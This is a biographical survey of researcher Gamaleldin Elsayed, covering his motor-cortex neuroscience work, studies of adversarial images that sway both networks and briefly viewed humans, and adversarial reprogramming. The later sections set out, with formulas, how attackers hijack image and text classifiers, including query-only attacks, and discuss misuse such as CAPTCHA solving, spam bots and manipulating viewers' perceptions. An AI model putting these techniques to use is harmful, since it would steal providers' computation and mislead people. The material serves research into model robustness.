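# Gamaleldin F. Elsayed: research career from Columbia neuroscience to Google Brain and Google DeepMind

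## Elsayed's career in outline and his doctoral research at Columbia

Gamaleldin F. Elsayed is a machine-learning researcher who came to the field from electrical engineering and neuroscience. His best-known works are two 2018 papers, one on altered images that mislead both people and computer vision systems, and the other on adversarial reprogramming, which makes a trained network perform a new task by changing only its input. His Google Research page lists a B.S. in electronics engineering, with computer science as a second subject, from the American University in Cairo, and two master's degrees in electrical engineering, one from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and one from Washington University in St. Louis. He fenced on Egypt's sabre team at the 2008 Olympics before starting his graduate studies, and he completed a PhD in neuroscience at Columbia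 University in 2017. He then joined the Google AI Residency, a one-year training programme, before becoming a research scientist at Google Brain.

### Google Brain and the AI Residency

Google Brain was Google's research group for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In April 2023 Google merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Google announced the group's residency, originally called the Google Brain Residency, in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016, according to Google Research's *Google Brain Residency Program*. Google renamed the programme when it spread to other Google teams.

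The residency suited someone in Elsayed's position, as Google's flyer for the 2018 intake invited people with research experience in other fields, such as physics or bioinformatics, who wanted to apply machine learning in those fields (Google, 2017). Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program* compares the twelve-month residency to a year in a master's or doctoral programme. Residents spent two weeks on orientation and introductory classes, then a week on a short project, while they and the staff settled on longer projects and mentors. They could pick a project from a list or propose their own.

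*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) announced the arrival of the program's second class, 35 people, in the week of July 10, 2017. Elsayed almost certainly belonged to it. *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (Google Research, 2018) includes among that class's work a study of altered images and human vision, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). A footnote in the study credits his part to the residency.

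### Networks, perturbations and adversarial examples

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own factors, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the network further.

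An ImageNet classifier is a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The network takes a photograph as a grid of numerical pixel values and returns a probability for each category. A perturbation is a change added to such an input, for instance a small shift in every pixel value.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, a small perturbation changes a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The change to each pixel is less than 1/255 of the pixel's range, too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate such a perturbation, because the weights determine how each pixel affects the probability of each category. Elsayed and colleagues stress in the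 2018 paper that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake, and that the change need not be invisible or the answer disagree with human judgment. One can therefore at least ask whether adversarial examples for people exist.

### The doctorate with John Cunningham

Elsayed did his doctoral research on the brain, using largely statistical tools, in John Cunningham's laboratory at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Cunningham, a statistician who trained at Stanford, moved to Columbia in 2013 and led a research group at its Zuckerman Institute. Neuroscientists had studied one brain cell at a time for decades. By then, according to the institute, they could record hundreds at once, and a half-hour experiment could yield as much as a terabyte of data.

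His best-known result came from a collaboration with the neuroscientist Mark Churchland, who also moved from Stanford to Columbia. In 2012 they and their colleagues reported that when a monkey reaches for something, the joint activity of neurons in its motor cortex, the region that controls movement, follows a rhythmic, rotating pattern. No single cell displays this pattern, which appears only after dimensionality reduction replaces the separate activity of many neurons with a few patterns that they share. The most common method is principal component analysis. Simons Foundation's *A Tale of Two Brain Regions* (2018) gives the example of 100 neurons, in which the analysis might find a pattern common to 80 and ignore what is peculiar to individual cells.

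Elsayed gave his thesis talk, "Identification and Validation of Structures in neural Population Responses", on May 8, 2017 (Columbia University, *Thesis Seminar Talk by Gamaleldin Elsayed*, 2017). A neural population response is the joint activity of many recorded neurons over time and across experimental conditions, such as reaches in different directions. "Identification" refers to finding patterns in this activity, and "validation" to checking that a pattern is not just a consequence of something simpler. Each of these two tasks corresponds to a paper.

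### How motor cortex separates preparing from moving

The paper on identification starts from the old puzzle of why the arm stays still while an animal prepares a movement, even though neurons in motor cortex are active during both preparation and movement. Early models treated preparatory activity as a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to activate the muscles. That account fits poorly with how single neurons behave, since a neuron that fires most before a rightward reach may fire most during a leftward one.

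Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, set out three ways in which a population of neurons could both prepare a movement and produce it. They treated the activity of N neurons at one moment as a point in a space with N axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. As the conditions vary, the point usually moves in only a few directions, which define a subspace. Preparation and movement might share a subspace ("overlapping"). They might use perpendicular subspaces, with the activity in one unrelated to the activity in the other ("independent"). Or they might use perpendicular subspaces, with the activity in one still determining the activity in the other ("orthogonal but linked").

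The team trained two rhesus monkeys to touch the centre of a screen and wait. A target appeared at one of eight places around a circle, and after a delay of up to a second a cue told the monkey to reach for it. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, from primary motor cortex and the premotor area next to it. They compared neural activity in two 300-millisecond windows. The preparatory window began 150 milliseconds after the target appeared, and the movement window began 50 milliseconds before the hand moved.

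For every pair of neurons, the team measured how similarly the two responded during preparation and how similarly they responded during movement. The preparatory correlations accounted for little of the variation in the movement correlations (R² was 0.11 in one monkey and 0.09 in the other). Most neurons were active in both windows, and the team looked for but found no sign of separate preparation-only and movement-only groups that could explain the weak relationship.

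The main measure of the paper is the alignment index. Elsayed and colleagues ran principal component analysis separately on each window and kept the ten directions that captured most of the variance. The index is the preparatory variance that the ten movement directions capture, divided by the most that any ten directions could capture:

A = Tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₀)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, the columns of D are the ten movement directions, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The σ's are the ten largest singular values of C, which are the variances along the ten best preparatory directions. An index of 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none.

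In an example with two neurons and one direction per window, suppose that the two firing rates rise and fall together from one reach direction to the next during preparation, each with a variance of 5. The total variance of 10 then lies along the diagonal on which the two rates are equal. If one rate rises whenever the other falls during movement, the movement direction is perpendicular to that diagonal and captures none of this variance, so the index is 0 even though both cells are active in both windows. If only one cell varies during movement, the movement direction is that cell's axis, which captures 5 of the 10, so the index is 0.5.

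In both monkeys the index was close to zero. A low value could arise by chance, because two sets of directions picked at random in a space with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. So the team drew 10,000 random sets of directions, weighted by the covariance of the real recordings, and computed the index for those. The monkeys' values were significantly lower (P < 0.001). They were also lower than the values from four published models of motor cortex, two of them artificial neural networks. All four models had overlapping subspaces.

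That result rules out the "overlapping" scheme. To choose between the two remaining possibilities, the researchers looked for the best pair of exactly perpendicular subspaces. Two preparatory dimensions captured 68% and 70% of the preparatory variance in the two animals, and four movement dimensions captured 66% and 73% of the movement variance. They then used a linear formula to predict the population's state 100 milliseconds into the movement from its state before the go cue, with R² values of 0.95 and 0.97. A high R² is easy to get when fitting only eight reach directions, but the formula also did well on directions left out of the fitting, and far better than on shuffled data. This evidence suggests that motor cortex follows the "orthogonal but linked" scheme.

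The finding goes further than the earlier explanation of why the arm stays still during preparation. In 2014, co-author Matthew Kaufman, Churchland and others had reported that preparatory activity avoids the few directions that drive the muscles. Existing models met that condition while keeping preparatory activity inside the larger movement subspace. In the 2016 data, preparatory activity avoids the movement subspace almost entirely, and so also avoids the muscle-driving directions. The team found the same separation in earlier recordings made with different equipment and a more varied reaching task.

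Elsayed and colleagues did not explain what lets activity pass from one subspace to the other. They built a small simulation in which a preparatory state flows into a separate rotating system just before the movement. It reproduced the main features of the data, with an alignment index of 0.04, but they had built in the separation and hand-coded the switch that started the flow. They acknowledged that a realistic network would need its own switching mechanism, and that it was unclear how such a network could switch so abruptly and still show the smooth activity seen during movement.

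Other researchers quickly took up the result. Hennig (2018), for example, cited it to support the idea that spare dimensions in neural activity let an animal prepare a movement without making it. Elsayed also stayed involved in the Columbia work after moving to Google. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) reported in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* that the preparatory events occur regardless of how the movement is triggered.

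### Testing whether a population pattern is new

The 2016 study used random directions to check whether a striking number could follow from the general shape of the data. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a general method for this kind of check in *Structure in neural population recordings*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*.

The rotating pattern of 2012 is a good example. Neurons change their firing rates smoothly, and some peak later than others. Plotting one smooth bump against a slightly later one produces a loop. An analyst who searches a hundred-dimensional recording for the view with the clearest rotation might therefore find rotation in data with only smoothness and staggered timing. It is hard to guess how much rotation to expect, and the usual control, shuffling the data, is too lenient. Shuffling destroys the smoothness along with all other structure, so real recordings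 show more rotation than shuffled ones even when smoothness and timing alone produce it.

Elsayed and Cunningham proposed comparing the recording with surrogate data, artificial data sets that keep chosen simple features and are otherwise random. The main features they chose were correlations across time (a neuron's firing rate resembles its rate a moment later), across neurons (some cells respond alike) and across conditions (similar reaches evoke similar activity). The analyst calculates a score for the claimed pattern in the recording, repeats the whole analysis on many surrogates, and counts how often a surrogate scores at least as high. If many do, the pattern is an expected by-product of these features.

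The paper gives two ways to build the surrogates. Corrected Fisher randomization shuffles the real data, then uses numerical optimization to restore the listed features. Tensor maximum entropy treats the recording as a three-dimensional block of numbers (times, neurons and conditions). It draws surrogates from the highest-entropy probability distribution over such blocks that has the right means and the right three sets of covariances on average. Having the highest entropy means that the distribution adds as little further structure as possible. With constraints of this kind, the distribution is Gaussian.

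The p-value can depend heavily on which features of the data the surrogates must keep. Suppose someone records two neurons at six moments during a reach, both rates climb steadily through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the claim is that the neurons change in step. Their correlation is 1. If the surrogates are made by shuffling the second neuron's six values, only one of the 720 possible orders gives a correlation that high, so the pattern looks very unlikely to be chance (p = 1/720, or about 0.14%). But nearly all of those orders are jagged, unlike real firing rates. If the surrogates must keep the steady drift, the second neuron's rate can only climb or fall steadily, so half of the surrogates match the data (p = 1/2).

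More conditions strengthen the claim only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the two neurons drift in the same direction as each other in each of eight different reaches, sometimes both up and sometimes both down. If the reaches are independent, a surrogate matches all eight with probability 1/2⁸, or 1/256. If the second neuron always drifts the same way for neighbouring targets, so that the eight reaches amount to two groups of four, the probability rises to 1/4. If the surrogates also keep the correlation between the two neurons, every surrogate shows the pattern, and the claim only restates that correlation.

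One of the published findings that Elsayed and Cunningham tested came from Cunningham's own collaboration. It concerned how well activity in motor cortex during reaching fitted a simple linear rule, in which the population's present state determines how it will change next. The recordings fitted the rule better than surrogate data that kept all three kinds of correlation, so the finding passed the test. This shows only that those correlations don't explain the pattern, and a critic who suspects another simple cause has to build it into the surrogates and run the test again. A pattern that fails the test may still be real and even useful to the animal, but it isn't evidence of anything beyond the correlations that produce it.

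## Altered images that mislead both computer vision and people

In the study he led as an AI Resident, Elsayed asked whether images that mislead computer vision can also mislead people. Calculating a perturbation normally requires a network's weights, and nobody can read the equivalent from a brain. So Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool other models that its maker has never inspected. An image that could fool many different networks might also fool a person.

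### Transfer between models

Several of Elsayed's co-authors had already worked on adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, at Google Brain, had co-written the 2013 paper that drew deep-learning researchers' attention to them and led the 2014 paper that the panda-to-gibbon picture comes from. He had also invented generative adversarial networks in 2014, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by competing with another that learns to tell them from real ones. With Nicolas Papernot, then at Pennsylvania State University, Goodfellow had found that adversarial examples transfer even between different kinds of program, for instance from a neural network to a decision tree, which classifies through a chain of simple tests. With Alexey Kurakin, also at Google Brain, he had found that adversarial examples can still fool a classifier that receives them through a camera.

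Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another Google Brain researcher, had introduced diffusion models with three colleagues in 2015. These networks learn to generate images by reversing a process that gradually turns images into noise, and many later image generators use them. Shreya Shankar came from Stanford and Brian Cheung from the University of California, Berkeley. The acknowledgements include John Cunningham of Columbia.

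A perturbation made for a single network may exploit a quirk of that network. Earlier research had shown that a perturbation optimized against five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth, presumably because it has to use features that the networks share. Such perturbations are sometimes meaningful to people too. When another team altered a photograph of a cat so that a network would label it a computer from many angles, the picture took on computer-like features. When Elsayed's team altered a cat photograph to fool more and more networks at once, it came to look more like a dog. In the February 2018 preprint of the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues warned that such an image may simply be turning into a picture of a dog.

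Either answer would have been useful to security researchers. If brains resist these images, they have some mechanism for doing so that engineers could look for. If brains don't, it may make more sense to build systems that stay secure even when their vision component is fooled.

### How the team made the images

The team merged some of ImageNet's narrow categories into six familiar classes in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

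The attack used ten ImageNet classifiers of six designs. All were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The team added a layer that imitates the retina in front of each network. Human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees, so the layer blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the centre. The team based the amount of blur on measurements from macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without the blur, the attack could have relied on fine detail near the edges that a person looking at the centre would not see.

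For each photograph, a program repeated one small step many times:

X_new = clip(X_old − α · sign(∇J)), where J = −log P(target class)

Here X_old is the current image, and P is the probability of the target class, combined across the ten networks with a geometric mean. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇J gives the direction of change that would make the target class less probable, so the step moves the value by α = 2 levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, in the opposite direction. The "clip" operation then keeps every value within ε of the original. With ε = 32, a pixel value that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 68 to 132, and needs 16 steps to reach either limit. For the main condition, the team kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

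A change of 32 levels is visible on a screen. The team chose a limit large enough to make an effect on people more likely, but small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would generally still name the original object. Before testing people, they tried the images on two networks outside the ensemble. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition.

### The experiment on 38 people

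Each of 38 subjects sat 61 centimetres from a fast-refreshing screen and looked at a cross. An image replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, masked the image. The subject then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image, for example as "cat" or "dog". Subjects completed between 140 and 950 trials each.

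The short exposure made small effects easier to detect. People who have time to study a picture of a cat almost never get it wrong, so their answers would not reveal a slight pull toward "dog". A brief, masked image also leaves little time for the brain's later visual areas to send signals back to earlier ones. Signals in the ten networks travel only forwards, so limiting this feedback should make the brain behave more like them.

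The team used two controls to test whether people were responding to what the networks respond to, or making more mistakes only because any added pattern makes an image harder to recognize. In the "flip" condition, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal or vegetable underneath, and it changed the outside networks' answers in no more than about 1.5% of cases. In the "false" condition, neither answer was right, so damage to the picture alone would give subjects no reason to prefer one answer over the other. For example, a subject sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog", with ε raised to 40.

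### Results by pair

In the false condition, subjects chose the class that the perturbation targeted significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, then cats and dogs, then broccoli and cabbage. Subjects answered fastest where the bias was strongest, which would fit greater confidence, although an ordering of only three groups is weak evidence.

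When the right answer was available, subjects made more mistakes on adversarial images than on either clean images or images with the flipped perturbation. The difference between adversarial and flipped images was highly significant for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001 for each), but only borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Spiders and snakes had shown the strongest bias in the other test, and the study contains no explanation for this discrepancy. Fewer people did the spider and snake sessions (24, against 35 and 32 for the other pairs), which may be part of the reason.

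The paper's most striking picture is a spider that four of six subjects took for a snake after a brief look. One of the four people who saw the clean version made the same mistake, so the picture illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported the same data again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and gave the overall size of the effect. The adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

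Elsayed and colleagues changed the title from "Human and Computer Vision" in the preprint to "Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" in the version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They also removed the abstract's statement that these were the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans. The narrower title matches the experiment, since the team judged that viewers without a time limit generally still recognized the original object. They offered two explanations for this. Feedback in the brain may make people truly more robust, in which case engineers could copy it. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to other images that attacks on networks without such feedback cannot find.

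### Smaller changes and unlimited time

The 2023 follow-up appeared in *Nature Communications*, with Elsayed as last author and most of the original team among the eleven authors. Veerabadran and colleagues began with three weaknesses of the 2018 experiment. Its perturbations were larger than usual in machine learning, and they might have covered up the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. Participants also had only two choices, so more errors could mean that an altered cat looked less like a cat, not more like a dog. The false condition in the 2018 experiment had already partly addressed this last point. There is some evidence that the perturbations covered up useful features. When 50 new participants sorted cats and dogs with no time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

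In the new experiments, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Because both versions showed the same object, such as an omelette, the object itself could not favour either answer. Each pixel could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of three experiments.

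| Experiment | The two versions of one photograph | Choices that matched the networks, above the 50% of chance | Effect at 2 levels (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to be more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat altered to be less so | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Another object altered toward "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
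| 4 | Another object altered toward "cat", and the same object altered toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Cohen's d measures an effect in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and was present for every class tested. Experiment 4 gives the best evidence that the perturbation's direction matters. People chose differently between the same two images depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture. However, the question is strange to ask about an omelette, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) acknowledge in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

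People remain far less susceptible than networks. In Experiment 4, with changes of 2 levels, people made the choice that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined the choice on some trials and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined 4 choices in 100 for people and about 71 in 100 for the network.

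The follow-up also tested two guesses that Elsayed's team had made in 2018. They were right that a smaller ε would be enough, but wrong that the retina layer was important, since its blur produced no reliable increase in the bias. A network also doesn't need to resemble the brain's visual system to produce images that influence people. In a fifth experiment, participants compared images made with convolutional networks to images made with self-attention networks, which let every part of an image influence every other part and are not based on anatomy. Participants preferred the self-attention images by 10 to 13 points above chance (d = 0.91). The perturbations in those images followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

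### How alike people and networks are

Researchers already disagreed about whether people and networks interpret adversarial images similarly. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often tell which label a machine will give such an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, varied greatly from image to image, and fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Their criticism applies less to Elsayed's experiments, which used flipped or mirrored perturbations and, in Experiment 4, asked two different questions about the same pair of images.

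A more direct challenge, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), appeared in the same month as the follow-up. Participants saw altered images for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine classes. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected their answers, but those from a network that had gone through adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, changed about 90% of them. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect hardly changed with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing was not the cause.

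These perturbations were small only by some standards. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change across the image, which works out at a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value. That is more than the follow-up's maximum of 16 and less than the 2018 study's 32. The weak result for ordinary networks is compatible with the follow-up's findings. With nine classes to choose from and the original object in plain view, a bias of a few percentage points would be easy to miss, and the follow-up's paired images were designed to reveal such a bias. The 2018 study therefore found a faint version of an effect that the right kind of network can make very strong. Brain-scan research is consistent with this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports brain-like responses to tiny image changes in models built on adversarially trained networks, but not in those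 built on standard ones.

The 2018 paper also said that people and networks draw strikingly similar boundaries between classes, which is a stronger claim than that the same altered images can mislead both. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that perturbations can transfer between systems that match only in part. They generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

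The chance-level figure shows only that none of the four classifiers stood out. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with a person on any such image, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, a real resemblance, but people agreed with one another much more often, at 81.3%.

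### Manipulating people, and helping them

In the preprint, Elsayed's team discussed how someone might misuse the effect. They could train networks on people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then use those networks to make a face in a news photograph or political advertisement seem more or less trustworthy. The team also raised the possibility that someone could influence people's emotions or behaviour with "supernormal stimuli", exaggerated signals that provoke a stronger response than anything natural. The conference version kept a shorter warning that altered photographs of a politician might affect an election.

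None of the experiments tested whether a perturbation can change how trustworthy a politician looks, as opposed to making the politician look slightly more like a cat, and Veerabadran and colleagues still described this as an open question in 2023. They were concerned about scale, because a program can produce such images automatically and an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could be reliable across a population. For AI safety, Elsayed and Mozer suggested that researchers could measure how closely a vision model matches human perception by testing whether its adversarial images also affect people.

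The preprint also suggested benign uses, such as designing more intuitive interfaces and making images more salient for air traffic controllers and radiologists, who do tedious work in which lapses are dangerous. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) developed something close to the medical idea in *L-WISE*, which used adversarially trained networks to strengthen the features that mark an image as belonging to its true class. They taught novices to identify moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue, starting with easy, strongly enhanced images and gradually moving to harder, less altered ones. On new, unaltered images, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's, and their training took 20% to 23% less time.

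## Adversarial reprogramming and a training method for robustness

The altered images in the human-vision study pushed a classifier toward a wrong answer. In June 2018, four months after that study's preprint, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein described a more ambitious attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, which makes someone else's network perform a task chosen by the attacker. They presented the paper in 2019 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

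### A program in the form of a picture

Earlier attacks aimed either to cause any mistake or to force an output that the attacker had picked beforehand, such as "toaster" for every photograph. The attacker had no use for the answer. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker has a real task, such as counting the squares in a picture, and wants the network to work out answers that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker must do this by adding a single pattern to every input. Elsayed and colleagues call the pattern a program because it stays the same while the inputs change.

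Suppose that the network computes f(x) and the attacker wants g(x̃), where x̃ is a different kind of input. The attacker needs one cheap conversion, h_f, that turns x̃ into something the network accepts, and another, h_g, that turns the network's output into an answer to the attacker's question, so that

h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃)

In the experiments f was an ImageNet classifier and x̃ a small image. The first conversion put the small image in the middle of a large learned pattern, and the second was a fixed table in which ImageNet labels stood for the attacker's answers. The pattern and the finished input are

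pattern = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + pattern

W holds one adjustable number for each colour value of each pixel. The mask M is 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies W and M entry by entry. The tanh function squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1 that the networks take as input. X̃ is the small image padded to full size. The team used the mask to make the pictures easier to interpret, but it isn't essential.

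To find W, the attacker collects labelled examples of the new task and minimizes

loss = −log Prob(stand-in label for the right answer | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the ImageNet label that stands for the right answer. The second keeps the numbers in W from growing large, which reduces overfitting. The process resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights. The attacker needs to know those weights, as with an ordinary adversarial example.

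### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

For the simplest task, the team generated 36-by-36-pixel images with one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. Inception V3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. The counting image filled less than 1.5% of the input, and the frame around it had about 264,000 adjustable values.

The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "tench" meant one, "white shark" three and "ostrich" ten. When a training image had three squares, the program adjusted the frame to make "white shark" more probable. The attacker could then put a new image in the frame, read the label and look up the number. Inception V3 gave the correct count for 99.93% of 100,000 test images.

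The team repeated this on five other networks and added two harder tasks: classifying handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test images. Guessing would give about 10% in every column.

| Network | Counting | MNIST | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
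| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 | 93.25 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are modest, about what a simple network without convolutional filters would reach. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether this was because no frame can do much better or because better frames are hard to find. Reprogramming still worked, with lower accuracy, when they made the pattern small or faint or hid it inside an ordinary photograph.

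### What makes a network reprogrammable

The team shuffled the pixels of the digits until the images looked like noise. Accuracy hardly changed, and in four of the six networks it went up. The reprogramming therefore can't depend mainly on the digits resembling photographs enough for the networks to reuse what they had learned about edges and curves.

Adversarial training did not prevent reprogramming either. An adversarially trained version of Inception V3 could still be reprogrammed to classify digits with 97.52% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary version. Such training prepares a network for small changes to the kind of photographs it was trained on, whereas a reprogramming pattern can be as strong as the attacker likes and surrounds a different kind of image.

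A purely linear model is immune to adversarial reprogramming. Its output is v₁·x̃ + v₂·θ, a weighted sum of the small image x̃ and the pattern θ around it. The pattern adds the same constant for every image, so it can make the model favour one answer but can't change how the model weights the image's pixels.

Nonlinear units remove this obstacle because they let the frame reverse the network's response to a pixel without changing any weights. For example, suppose a toy network outputs max(0, x + a) − max(0, 2x + b), where x is the brightness of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and the frame determines a and b. If both are 0, the output is −x, which falls as the pixel gets brighter. If the frame keeps a at 0 but makes b equal to −10, the second unit stays at zero and the output becomes x, which rises as the pixel gets brighter.

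The last column of the table shows the results for networks with random weights instead of trained ones. Only one of the six came close to the accuracy it reached with trained weights. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming, but the result surprised them because random networks also have a rich structure. They suggested that the cause might be something simple, such as badly scaled weights.

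That guess was largely right. In 2022 Englert and Lazić, in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, examined batch normalization layers, which shift and rescale the signals passing through a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so with the default settings these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić fed each random network a single batch of 50 images of pure noise, let the layers record their averages, and then froze the network. They could then reprogram all six networks to read MNIST digits, with accuracies between 72.0% and 91.8%.

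Inception V3 reached 90.2% and the 101-layer ResNet 90.9%, about 45 and 73 percentage points above the 2018 figures for untrained versions. The comparison is not exact because these results come from blending an enlarged digit faintly into the pattern, which worked better than putting it in a frame. Trained networks still did somewhat better, but most of the gap that Elsayed's team saw had little to do with what the networks had learned.

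Englert and Lazić also proved that, if the input is large enough, some patterns can make random two-layer networks almost perfectly accurate on a simple two-class problem. Their construction works like the toy network above, leaving alone the units that help with the new task and pushing down those that hinder it. The network must have no more units than the input has dimensions, so that one pattern can set every unit's offset separately. They also proved that very long training on certain data can make a two-layer network impossible to reprogram for some tasks, but did not test this second result experimentally.

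Predicting which networks can be reprogrammed is a separate problem. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) failed to reprogram a small network that classified handwritten Chinese digits to classify MNIST digits, which had seemed an easy case. They succeeded with an ImageNet classifier, even though its original task was much less similar to classifying MNIST digits.

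Zheng and colleagues' explanation starts from the gradient for each training image, which gives the direction the pattern should change in to suit that image. The same pattern is used for every image, so it helps if the gradients don't cancel out. They measured this as the size of the average gradient divided by the average size of the gradients, where size means the sum of absolute values. For two images with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the ratio is 0, since any change that helps one hurts the other. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. By their analysis, larger frames should also help, because more pixels contribute.

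Across fourteen reprogramming tasks, they found that these factors were associated with whether reprogramming succeeded. Englert and Lazić object that the ratio correlated significantly with accuracy only when measured after reprogramming, which is too late to predict it. *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a 2025 survey of the field by Ye, Cai and colleagues, still lists when and why reprogramming works among the main open problems.

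### The harms that the team foresaw

Elsayed and colleagues were most directly concerned about theft of computation. Once an attacker has a pattern, each use takes almost no computation beyond adding it to an image, and the network's owner pays for the rest. In their example, an attacker reprograms a cloud photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and uses the solutions to open spam accounts.

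They saw another major danger in people using a service in ways that violate its provider's code of ethics. They also mentioned turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. They suggested that recurrent networks, which process sequences and can in principle carry out any computation, might be open to much more general reprogramming.

The 2018 experiments did not demonstrate a practical attack. The attacker had the network's weights, which a commercial service does not give out, and reading MNIST digits takes so little computation that nobody needs to steal it. The threat would be more serious if an attacker could succeed using only queries to the network.

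### From attack to cheap adaptation

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial reprogramming to text and studied the query-only setting. An attacker can't add a faint pattern to a word, so they learned a substitution table. It replaces each word or letter of the new input with one in the target network's vocabulary, based on a window of five neighbouring symbols.

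In one case they reprogrammed a network that sorts questions by type to identify the language of surnames. The table turned "Hong" into "sport cremat substance university is off", which the network classified as a question about an entity, the label that stood for Korean. Across fifteen combinations of network and task, accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.7% when the attacker had full access to the weights, and from 68.6% to 95.0% when the attacker could see only the label that the network returned. In the second setting they trained the table by trial and error, rewarding it for right answers and penalizing it for wrong ones.

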